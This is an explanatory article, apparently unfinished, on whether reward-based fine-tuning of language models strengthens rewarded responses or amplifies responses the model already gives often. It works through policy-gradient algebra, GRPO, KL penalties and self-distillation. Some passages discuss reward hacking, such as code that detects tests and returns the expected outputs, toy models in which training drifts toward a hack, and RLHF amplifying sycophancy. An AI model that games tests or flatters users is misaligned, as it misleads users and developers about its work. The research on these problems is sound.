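# Whether reward-based fine-tuning reinforces the rewarded response or the outputs a model already produces often

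## Two explanations of what reward training does

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining) and then usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the reward stage, the model generates its own answers to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm uses the scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the scorer is a second model built to predict human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when it is a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code.

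A behaviour may be common after reward-based fine-tuning because it scored well. Training may also have amplified a behaviour that was already common, since the algorithm learns only from responses the model itself produced, and the model produces some responses far more often than others.

### One training step

A *response* is one complete output of the model to one prompt, such as "What is 17 × 24?", including any reasoning it writes before the answer. The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026, preliminaries). Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *prior probability* of a response, or of a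 kind of response, is the probability the model gives it before the training in question.

Suppose the algorithm samples eight responses. Five end in 398, two in the correct answer, 408, and one in 418. A checker gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each of the others 0. The algorithm subtracts a *baseline*, here the average reward of 0.25, from each reward. The result is the *advantage*, which is +0.75 for each response ending in 408 and −0.25 for each of the other six. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It then draws new samples from the slightly changed model and repeats the process.

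These methods are called *policy gradient* methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks their update into two factors: a direction in which to move the model's weights to make a given output more likely, and a number for how good that output was.

Subtracting the baseline makes the reward relative. A response gains by scoring above the others in its group, so if all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the scores would not change the model. According to the textbook's chapter *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, many developers therefore sample several answers, for instance sixteen, to each candidate problem before training, and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

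Comparing samples for the same prompt is the distinguishing feature of *GRPO*, group relative policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert notes that it then assigns the same value to every token of a response. The layout and wording of a correct answer, and any errors in its working, therefore receive the same upward push as the final number.

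Algorithms often take several gradient steps on one batch of samples, and *clipping* limits how far such an update may change a token's probability relative to the model that sampled it. Once the probability has moved past the limit in the intended direction, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The *KL penalty* keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of its starting point, though many recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats clipping, the KL penalty and the estimated advantage as additions to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward. Clipping and the KL penalty both use probabilities that an earlier version of the model assigned, so they could make an update depend on how common a response already was, even when the response's score does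 not depend on that.

### Training on filtered and unfiltered samples

Developers can also train a model on its own responses without a policy gradient. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses, keep those that a scorer rates highest and train the model on them as if they were example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the loss function is the same as in instruction tuning. In the arithmetic example, the filter keeps the two responses ending in 408, and training raises the probability of both. The model is not trained on the other six, and their probabilities tend to fall only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

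Fine-tuning on correct responses is more similar to a policy-gradient method than the names suggest. In the gradient given in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) for rewards of 0 and 1, the reward multiplies each response's contribution, so wrong responses contribute nothing. Without a baseline, one policy-gradient step on fresh samples is therefore, up to a scaling factor, a fine-tuning step on the correct ones. Adding a baseline explicitly lowers the probability of wrong responses. The methods also differ in where their training text comes from. As *Select and Improve* (2026) describes them, supervised fine-tuning maximizes the log-probability of responses in a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of responses that the current model generates, so its training data change as the model does.

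Fine-tuning on unselected samples removes the scorer. The model trains on all eight responses, five of which end in 398, which makes this a natural comparison for testing whether frequency alone reinforces a response. If the model already gave 398 about five times in eight, the batch matches its existing behaviour, and it isn't obvious that training on it should change that proportion at all, even though most of the examples end in 398.

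### The two explanations and their predictions

Under the reward explanation, a response's probability changes according to its reward relative to the alternatives. Under the frequency explanation, responses the model already gave often become more likely and rare ones less likely, regardless of their reward. The *reward effect* is the part of a change in a response's probability that depends on its reward, and the *frequency effect* is the part that depends on how often the model already produced it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made a similar distinction. According to his law of effect, from 1898, responses with satisfying results become more likely to recur in the same situation. According to his law of exercise, repetition strengthens the link between a situation and a response.

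A single training run can have both effects, and most of the serious disagreement is about how large each one is and under what conditions. Considering each explanation on its own is still useful because the two predict different results in cases an experimenter can set up.

| Case | Reward explanation | Frequency explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A frequent response that earns no reward (398 above) | Its probability falls | Its probability rises, or at least holds |
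| A rare response that earns a reward (408 above) | Its probability rises once the model samples it | It stays rare or becomes rarer |
| Rewards drawn at random | No consistent direction, only drift by luck | The responses that were already common gain |

The table omits frequent responses that earn a reward, because both explanations predict that these will become more frequent. Unfortunately, this case is very common. If a model improves on problems it already solved more than half the time, the improvement is consistent with both explanations.

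Random rewards seem to be the cleanest test. A *random reward* is drawn by chance, independently of the response, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. If a coin toss decides each of the eight rewards, some of the 398s become more likely and some less likely, and the reward explanation predicts that these changes cancel on average. The frequency explanation predicts *sharpening*, in which probability shifts toward outputs that were already likely. Sharpening should lower *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different outputs.

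When rewards are random, a model's common responses collect more of them because the model samples those responses more often. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give this as a reason to expect random rewards to reinforce common responses. But common responses also collect more of the zeros, and with a baseline in place, every zero makes the response less likely. Collecting more rewards by chance therefore doesn't give common responses an advantage, and the finding that random rewards improve some models' mathematics needs a more specific mechanism.

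Under both explanations, the result of training depends partly on which responses the starting model samples. The algorithm updates on sampled responses, so a response that the model never samples receives no direct update, however well it would have scored, though its probability can still change indirectly because all responses share the same weights. In an experiment that shows this limit, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, with no reward for near misses. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the quotation in none of 10,000 test samples before the training and in none afterwards. When the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to raise the quotation's probability to 42.8 percent, training with the same reward raised it to 100 percent.

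Both explanations predict this result. The prior probability decided the outcome, as the frequency explanation predicts, but the reward explanation also predicts the failure, because the failed run never produced a reward. Their predictions differ only for responses that the model samples at least occasionally. Evidence that training "depends on the base model" is common in this literature, but much of it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

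The answer matters most when a trained model does something its developers did not want. For example, a coding model might, after reward training, often write programs that detect the test cases and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. If the behaviour spread because the tests rewarded it, the developers should repair the tests. If the starting model already wrote such programs often and training amplified them because they were frequent, better tests would not remove the cause, and the developers would have to look at the pretraining text or the example answers.

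The same question arises over how much credit training deserves for good behaviour. Researchers often study this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For problems that a model solves in one sample out of twenty, pass@1 is 5 percent, but pass@100 is above 99 percent. Training that raises pass@1 to 90 percent makes the model far more useful, even though it could already produce the correct responses. That alone doesn't show that training reinforces frequent outputs, because the correct responses were rare beforehand and training must somehow have favoured them over the more common incorrect ones.

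### Early statements in alignment writing

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, came to the question from a different worry, that training a system on reward would make reward its goal. Alex Turner argued against this in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it rather than becoming the system's goal. If a robot receives reward after putting rubbish in a bin, the update reinforces whatever was active in the network at the time, such as the computations for recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Computations about obtaining reward are reinforced only if they were already running.

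In this explanation, reward determines when training strengthens something, but what it can strengthen depends on what is already in the network. In a footnote, Turner describes the idea as ultimately a claim about how updates depend on the existing weights, and suggests that training can more easily extend abstractions a network already has.

Turner narrowed the claim in a November 2022 edit, withdrawing the statement that reward reinforces antecedent computations in policy-gradient methods as "not true in general". Turner replaced it with the weaker claim that training uses reward to upweight certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations. The correction is sensible because a policy gradient makes a sampled output more or less probable through whatever weight change has that effect, and that change need not strengthen the process that produced the output. Turner also concedes in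 the essay that the analysis did not yet cover systems that start out as pretrained language models, which is the case at issue here.

Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates part of Turner's argument in plainer terms. The model acts, a reward function rates the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the highly rated actions more likely next time. The model never receives the reward in this basic setup. Ringer suggests thinking of reward as a means of selection rather than an incentive, and compares the process to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do, without giving any of them biscuits. The comparison fits the point about unsampled responses, since a breeder can't select for something no dog does. It fits less well in other respects, because gradient descent changes a single network rather than choosing among a population.

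Neither post reports new experiments, but Ringer discusses a relevant one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept heading right. Ringer thinks the reward had selected equally for "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right", since both earned the same during training. The preference for heading right must therefore have come from something other than the reward, such as which habit was easier for the network to learn.

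## What one policy-gradient step does to frequent and rare responses

A language model's billions of weights influence every response, so no one can work out on paper how an update will change each probability. Much of the theory therefore uses a smaller policy that chooses among a short list of responses to one prompt, with one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each response. Here, a few lines of algebra show how reward and prior probability affect the update.

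### The expected update

The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. For a response y with logit θ(y),

p(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)),

where the sum runs over every response z on the list. Only differences between logits matter. Raising one logit by 0.1 multiplies the odds of its response against any other by exp(0.1), or about 1.105.

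The average reward is R = Σ p(z) r(z), and a policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on R. A small increase in θ(y) raises p(y) at the rate p(y)(1 − p(y)) and lowers every other probability p(z) at the rate p(y)p(z). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

change in θ(y) = step size × p(y) × (r(y) − R).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this update. The term r(y) − R is the advantage, where the baseline R is the average reward over all possible responses rather than over a sample. The logit rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative. The probability is always positive, so it only scales the change.

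The probability factor comes from sampling. A response the model gives 30 percent of the time makes up about 30 percent of the samples, so it receives about 30 percent of the adjustments. Each sampled response also changes the logits of the others, but with this baseline those changes cancel on average.

Suppose a policy chooses among three responses, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The average reward is 0.4, and one step of size 1 has the following effect.

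| Response | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

A and B earned the same reward, but A's logit rose three times as much, so the odds of A to B went from 3 to about 3.4. A's increase of 0.18 is the product of a reward factor and a frequency factor, so it can't be split into a part due to each. If either factor were zero, A's logit would not change.

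C was the most common response and lost the most, which contradicts the simplest frequency explanation, that common responses gain whatever they score. Among wrong responses, the update lowers the logits of the more frequent ones further. If C were two different errors with probabilities 0.50 and 0.10, their logits would fall by 0.20 and 0.04, and the odds between them would shrink from 5 to about 4.3. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same asymmetry in its own theoretical setup. There, a correct response gains in proportion to its probability under the starting model, while training penalizes likely errors more strongly and so flattens the distribution over errors.

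### Two responses with the same reward

Subtracting B's logit change from A's shows how quickly the two responses drift apart. The logarithm of the odds of A to B changes at the rate

(p(A) − p(B)) × advantage,

which is positive as long as A is the more probable of the two and both score above average. As the gap between their probabilities widens, the first factor grows.

For very small steps, the example has an exact solution. If u is the ratio of A's probability to B's, and v is the ratio of C's to B's, then v(u − 1)³/u² stays at 5⅓ throughout training. By the time C has fallen from 0.60 to 0.10, A has risen to about 0.80, and B is back at 0.10 after peaking near 0.125. When C reaches 0.01, A is about 0.95 and B is about 0.04.

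B received the maximum reward every time, and its logit never fell. It still lost more than half of its original probability, because A's logit rose faster and the probabilities must sum to one. The reward determines whether a response's logit rises or falls, but the change in its probability also depends on how fast the competing logits grow.

Several papers contain versions of this result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves one for a policy that mixes several fixed component policies with adjustable weights, where the algebra is the same. Among equally good components, the ratio of an initially larger weight to a smaller one strictly increases. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the corresponding drift for GRPO. In a simulation with three correct tokens, one came to dominate the others, and it did so faster when the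 starting probabilities were more uneven. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and calls collapse onto a single outcome unavoidable for softmax policies trained on expected reward, which is too strong as a general statement. If every response earns the same reward, the expected update changes nothing. Two equally rewarded responses that start out equally likely also stay that way, at least until chance variation in sampling separates them. The drift toward a single response also slows as failures become rarer, because successes have a positive advantage only while some failures remain. In the example, the odds of A to B are about 24 when C is at 1 percent and about 74 when C is at 0.1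 percent.

### A frequent response against a slightly better one

If the reward for A drops to 0.8 while B's stays at 1, the average reward at the start is 0.34. A's logit then rises by 0.30 × 0.46 = 0.138 and B's by 0.10 × 0.66 = 0.066. B has the larger advantage, but A's logit rises about twice as much because the policy produces A three times as often.

If the step is repeated, A eventually stops gaining on B. The average reward rises toward 0.8, which shrinks A's advantage toward zero, while B's advantage stays at or above 0.2 for most of that time. With steps of size 1, the odds of A to B peak at about 4.9 after eleven steps, when A has a probability of 0.75 and B has 0.15. B then gains on A. Once the average reward passes 0.8, A is a below-average response and its logit starts to fall. After about forty steps, B is more probable than A.

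In July 2026, the AI alignment research group Geodesic used the same rewards to illustrate a practical worry. The group studies how the properties a model acquired in earlier training affect what it learns from reward. In its three-action model, the first action is a faithful attempt at a task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time and so earns an average reward of 0.8. The second is a hack that always earns the full reward of 1, and the third earns nothing.

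Training led to the hack when the hack and the faithful action started with equal probability. If the hack started out much rarer, the policy learned the faithful action first, then switched to the hack after enough further steps because that was the only remaining way to raise the average reward. Geodesic notes that the continuous-time dynamics in this model always converge to the highest-reward solution eventually, and its interactive simulation shows the trajectories veering toward the hack as the number of update steps increases.

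A developer who stopped training early could therefore conclude that it had reinforced the faithful behaviour, while one who stopped later could conclude the opposite, even with the same starting model and rewards. The frequency effect determines which response is more probable early on, and the reward effect determines which becomes more probable if training continues. When the two responses earn exactly the same reward, the one that started out more probable remains so throughout training.

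Geodesic's post calls the models a source of intuition and says they "definitely aren't proof" that large language models behave the same way. It lists open questions about what happens with many more than three actions, with several tasks at once, and with policies that don't have one independent logit per action.

### How long the best response can take

The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) recounts a 2021 proof by Agarwal and colleagues that the softmax policy gradient eventually converges to an optimal policy, which favors the best response, if the step size is small enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and does not show how long convergence takes.

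Mei and colleagues bounded how fast this update converges for a single prompt. After t steps, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point during training. They also proved that for large t the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best response and the runner-up, so the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

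The prior probability affects the bound through the constant c. If all K responses start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K. If the best response starts out rare, c can be tiny, and halving it quadruples the bound. The difficulty is that the gradient can nearly vanish while the policy is still far from optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best response has a probability of 2ε, where ε is very small. The average reward is then about 1 below the maximum, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

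A simulation in the same paper shows how sensitive training can be to small differences in the starting probabilities. Three responses had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 respectively, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved toward the response with reward 0.9 and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

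When several responses tie for the highest reward, the guarantee applies to the sum of their probabilities and doesn't determine which of them the policy will end up giving. Because their rewards are equal, no reward difference counteracts the drift toward the more frequent response.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that a mediocre but likely response can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Their setting has one best response, one mediocre response and a set of bad ones. If the best response is rare enough compared with the mediocre one, its probability at first falls, despite its larger advantage, until the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time. At that point all the gradients are close to zero, so the policy takes a long time to move away from the mediocre response.

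The researchers compared this with training on a deliberately wrong reward, which gave the middling response the lowest possible score. In their simulation, the true rewards were 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the middling one and −1 for the rest. With these rewards, the policy settled on the middling response and stalled. When they changed the 0.8 to −1, the probability of the best response rose directly. The less accurate reward made training faster because it no longer favored the middling response, which the policy produced often. The proof guarantees a smaller saving than "arbitrarily long" may suggest. If q is the initial probability of the best response, training takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) time with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/q with the altered one. For q of one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of about three, ignoring constants. The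 actual delay may be much longer, because the time given for the true reward is only a lower bound.

The same paper also shows that if two reward functions differ only on responses that are initially improbable, training on either produces almost the same policy for a limited period, which is longer the more improbable the responses are. This is not because the model rarely samples those responses, since Shang and colleagues assumed exact gradients, which include every response however rare. Each response's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its probability, and this alone is enough to make the contribution of improbable responses negligible.

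Learning can be far slower in tasks with several steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of situations with at most three possible actions in each. Even though every action started out equally likely and the gradients were exact, the number of iterations needed to converge grew faster than exponentially with the effective length of the task. This happens because each main link in the chain can be learned only after earlier ones, and the time to learn it is at least roughly the time for the link two places before, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first link takes 1,000 iterations, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

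No action started out more likely than the others, so the initial probabilities did not cause the delay. Training itself can make a good action rare before the reward for it becomes visible. This result is relevant to language models because they also produce responses step by step and often receive a reward only at the end. But Li and colleagues designed their problem to be as hard as possible, and it can't be used to estimate how long a typical training run would take.

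### The optimum under a KL penalty

All these results concern training on reward alone. With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

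p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The odds between two responses are therefore their odds in the reference model times exp((difference in reward)/β). When the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds. In the first example, with β = 0.5 and the starting policy as the reference, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.62, B 0.21 and C 0.17. B's probability has doubled, but the odds of A to B are still exactly 3.

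In another respect, the penalty gives the prior probability more influence. When A earns only 0.8, B eventually overtakes it without the penalty, but A can stay ahead permanently with the penalty. B overtakes A only if exp(0.2/β) is greater than 3, so for any β above about 0.18, the optimal policy gives A more often than B, even though B is the better response.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to study why models often agree with a user's mistaken belief more after training on human preferences than before. (They write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means strong optimization.) Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistake with probability p and corrects it with probability 1 − p. The change in p is then proportional to

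p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀),

where M₁ is the average of the exponential factor over agreeing responses and M₀ its average over correcting ones. Training increases agreement if M₁ is larger than M₀ and decreases it if M₁ is smaller, whatever the value of p.

The starting probability affects only the size of the change, which is largest for behaviours the model starts out showing about half the time, not for those that are already common. If M₁ is twice M₀, training doubles the odds of agreement. A model that agreed 50 percent of the time would then agree 67 percent of the time, while one that started at 1 percent would rise to 2 percent and one that started at 99 percent would rise to 99.5 percent.

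Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

They then tested whether that difference predicts the direction of change. They sampled N responses per question and kept the one with the highest score, rather than training a model on the rewards. A larger N means stronger selection, and it produced more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap controls the direction, at least for selection among samples. The researchers did not vary the starting probability, so only the algebra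 supports the p(1 − p) factor. They also point out that the average score reliably predicts the direction only when optimization is weak. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores could reverse it.

### Which results depend on the softmax form

The KL formula describes the best policy, which is the same for any model flexible enough to represent it. The drift between equally rewarded responses, by contrast, comes from how the policy gradient changes the logits, and other rules for increasing the same average reward do not produce it.

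*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the ordinary update with the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. For a softmax policy with exact gradients, the natural update amounts to adding the step size times each response's reward to its logit. Unlike the ordinary update, it has no probability factor, so two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. After t steps, the policy equals the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(t × step size).

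Another rule adjusts the probabilities directly instead of the logits. It adds an amount to each response's probability in proportion to its reward, then subtracts the same constant from every probability so that they still sum to one. Two equally rewarded responses then gain the same absolute amount, which is a larger relative gain for the rarer one. In the first example, each of the three rules has a different effect on A and B.

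| Update rule | A, B and C after one step | Odds of A to B (3 before the step) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient on logits, step size 1 | 0.383, 0.113, 0.504 | 3.4 |
| Natural policy gradient, step size 1 | 0.483, 0.161, 0.356 | 3.0 |
| Gradient on the probabilities themselves, step size 0.1 | 0.333, 0.133, 0.533 | 2.5 |

It is not obvious which row is closest to practice. Geodesic notes that GRPO is equivalent to the simple policy-gradient method in Geodesic's simulations, which corresponds to the first row, if GRPO makes a single update per batch and does not divide by the standard deviation. Researchers often interpret PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method for training on human preferences, as a form of natural policy gradient, which would place it nearer the second row. Mei and colleagues add that the natural policy gradient's advantage depends on exact gradients.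 When it has to estimate the gradient from sampled responses, it can settle permanently on a poor response, which their proof rules out for the ordinary update.

The guarantee that training eventually favors the best response also depends on each response having its own logit, which is not true of a language model. Shang and colleagues show that if the policy represents the best response and a mediocre one in opposed ways, so that raising one's logit lowers the other's, training may never reach the best response. If the two representations are similar, the mediocre response need not prevent training from reaching the best one.

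Their experiments on actual language models suggest that prior probability still matters, but less regularly than in the small model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two extra instructions, such as beginning the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half points could cause it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. This is what the theory predicts for a frequent response with a middling reward. But in other cases with equally uneven starting probabilities, the model learned both instructions quickly from half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

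In a second set of experiments, they trained four language models with 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward model would give the best result. If improbable responses hardly affect training, a reward model's mistakes on them should matter less, and weighting each mistake by the probability of the responses involved should improve the prediction. The weighting did not consistently improve it.

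## What happens when a model trains on its own unselected samples

When a model trains on all eight of its responses to the arithmetic question, five of them reinforce the wrong answer, 398. On average, a training step still leaves the proportions of the model's answers unchanged, because 398 appears in the samples only as often as the model already produces it.

### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient with equal rewards

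Without a baseline, a policy gradient differs from fine-tuning on fresh samples only in weighting each response by its reward. In the notation of *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), the policy gradient averages r(y)∇log p(y) instead of ∇log p(y), where r(y) is the reward for response y and p(y) is its probability. The gradient, ∇, is the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. If every reward is 1, the two methods are the same. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the special case in which every positive reward equals 1.

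In a policy with one logit per response, training on a single copy of y raises its logit by the step size times 1 − p(y). Training on any other response lowers y's logit by the step size times p(y). If y makes up a share q(y) of the training data, the average of these changes is q(y)(1 − p(y)) − (1 − q(y))p(y), which simplifies to

change in θ(y) = step size × (q(y) − p(y)).

Training makes a response more likely if its share of the training data is larger than its probability under the model. With unselected samples, the two are equal on average, so the expected change is zero for both frequent and rare responses.

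Suppose a model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1. Training on one sample of A raises A's logit by 0.1 times the step size and lowers B's by the same amount, so the log-odds of A to B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) rise by 0.2 times the step size. Training on one sample of B lowers the log-odds by 1.8 times the step size. The average change, in units of the step size, is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. A few updates would usually favor A, since about nine in ten samples are A, but one update on B cancels nine on A.

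The average gradient of log p over a model's own unselected samples is zero even when responses share weights, a condition under which many results for small policies fail. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument for the model's choice of each token. The average of ∇log p under the model's own distribution equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero whatever the network's architecture.

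The argument applies to a training step on fresh samples. If the model trains several times on the same batch, it starts to fit the chance variation in that batch. For example, if 398 had appeared six times in eight instead of five, repeated training would pull its probability toward 0.75, though another batch might have pulled it the other way.

### Temperature and truncation

Developers often change the model's output distribution when they sample by setting a *temperature* T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

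At a temperature of 0.5, A's share of the samples is 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.988, while the model gives A a probability of 0.9. Each training step then raises the log-odds of A to B by about 0.18 times the step size on average. A gains systematically only because it was already common, so this is a frequency effect in the full sense. If the model learns to match these samples, the odds of A to B go from 9 to 81. Sampling from the new model at the same temperature and training again to match the samples would take the odds to 6,561. At a temperature of 2, A's share of the samples is only 0.75, so training makes A less common.

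Truncation removes unlikely outputs before sampling. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable options, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable options whose total probability reaches p. If option A has a probability of at least 0.9, a top-p limit of 0.9 keeps only A, so A makes up all of the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that training never quite stops pushing down the probabilities of the removed options. Those options make up none of the data, but a softmax can only approach a probability of zero.

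Software applies temperature and truncation to one token at a time, so they do not rescale whole responses exactly as in this example. The identity still holds at each token, where q is the token's probability after both are applied.

Even when nobody filters the dataset for correctness, less visible choices can also make q differ from p. If the training code averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, it divides each response's contribution by its length. This has the same effect as a reward of 1/length, so it favours shorter responses. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of responses that the model often repeats word for word.

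### A reward filter changes the same term

A filter for correct answers also works by making q differ from p. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the eight arithmetic samples, the filter and the policy gradient have the following expected effects for a step size of 1.

| Answer | Probability p | Share q after the filter | q − p | Policy-gradient logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
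| 398 (wrong) | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.156 |
| 408 (correct) | 0.250 | 1 | +0.750 | +0.188 |
| 418 (wrong) | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.031 |

Each number in the last column is a quarter of the number to its left because the average reward is a quarter. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected policy gradient always equals the average reward times (q − p), where q is the share after filtering.

The two methods' results diverge as training continues, because only the policy gradient draws new samples. A model that fits the fixed dataset ends up with its original distribution restricted to correct responses. If the only two correct responses started with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, they would end at 0.75 and 0.25, still a ratio of 3 to 1, whereas the policy gradient would keep widening the gap between them.

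*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two methods on a synthetic counting task. Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base at a temperature of 1.0, then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. In the mixed-difficulty prompt set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 responses kept. Most of the kept data therefore came from prompts the model already usually answered correctly, where q was close to p from the start.

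Fine-tuning on its own unselected samples hardly changed the model's test accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. The original model scored 67.3 percent, and the fine-tuned versions averaged 65.9 to 69.6 percent. GRPO on the same prompts averaged 74.3 to 78.8 percent. For responses sampled at temperature 1.0, fine-tuning on unselected samples raised accuracy from 42.5 percent to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent. Some or all of that gain may come from formatting, because a GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3 percent.

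Fresh samples explain part of GRPO's lead. In a further test, Chaudhry repeated the filtering and fine-tuning three times, drawing new samples from the updated model each time. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the methods on one prompt set. GRPO drew new samples 300 times and also learned from failures. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, with three runs for each of the main settings.

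### Chance and commitment

Although the expected change is zero, each update in the two-response case moves the log-odds up or down, so they wander over many updates. Ten samples in a row will all be A at least 35 percent of the time, which makes A more probable than before. Whether the effect of such a run can become permanent depends on how strongly the algorithm updates on each sample.

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei and colleagues measure this reaction with the *committal rate*. Imagine that the sampler returns the same response at every step forever. The probability of all other responses, 1 − p, then shrinks as the number of steps t grows. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. (Formally it is a supremum, and it is infinite if the shrinking is exponential.)

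For the ordinary policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, the rate is 1. Each further sample of A adds less to its log-odds because the factor 1 − p shrinks. After t samples, the chance of drawing something else is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so another response is certain to appear eventually.

The natural policy gradient does not slow down in this way. When it has only one sampled response, it divides that response's reward by its probability so that the update is correct on average, then adds the result, times the step size, to that response's logit alone. Each time the response is sampled again, its logit therefore rises by at least the reward times the step size. As this repeats, the probability of the other responses shrinks exponentially. The committal rate is infinite, and there is a real chance that the algorithm never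 samples another response.

That chance can be large, as in the case of two responses that each earn a reward of 1 and start with a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the probability of the first response drawn rises to 0.88, then to 0.96 if the algorithm draws it again. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives about an 82 percent chance that the algorithm never draws the other response. The first response then dominates only because it was drawn first, since the two had equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, and the expected change in the log-odds is still zero at every step.

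Mei and colleagues proved that, when rewards are positive and observed without noise, an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best response only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse response. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates also satisfies it.

### What a baseline changes

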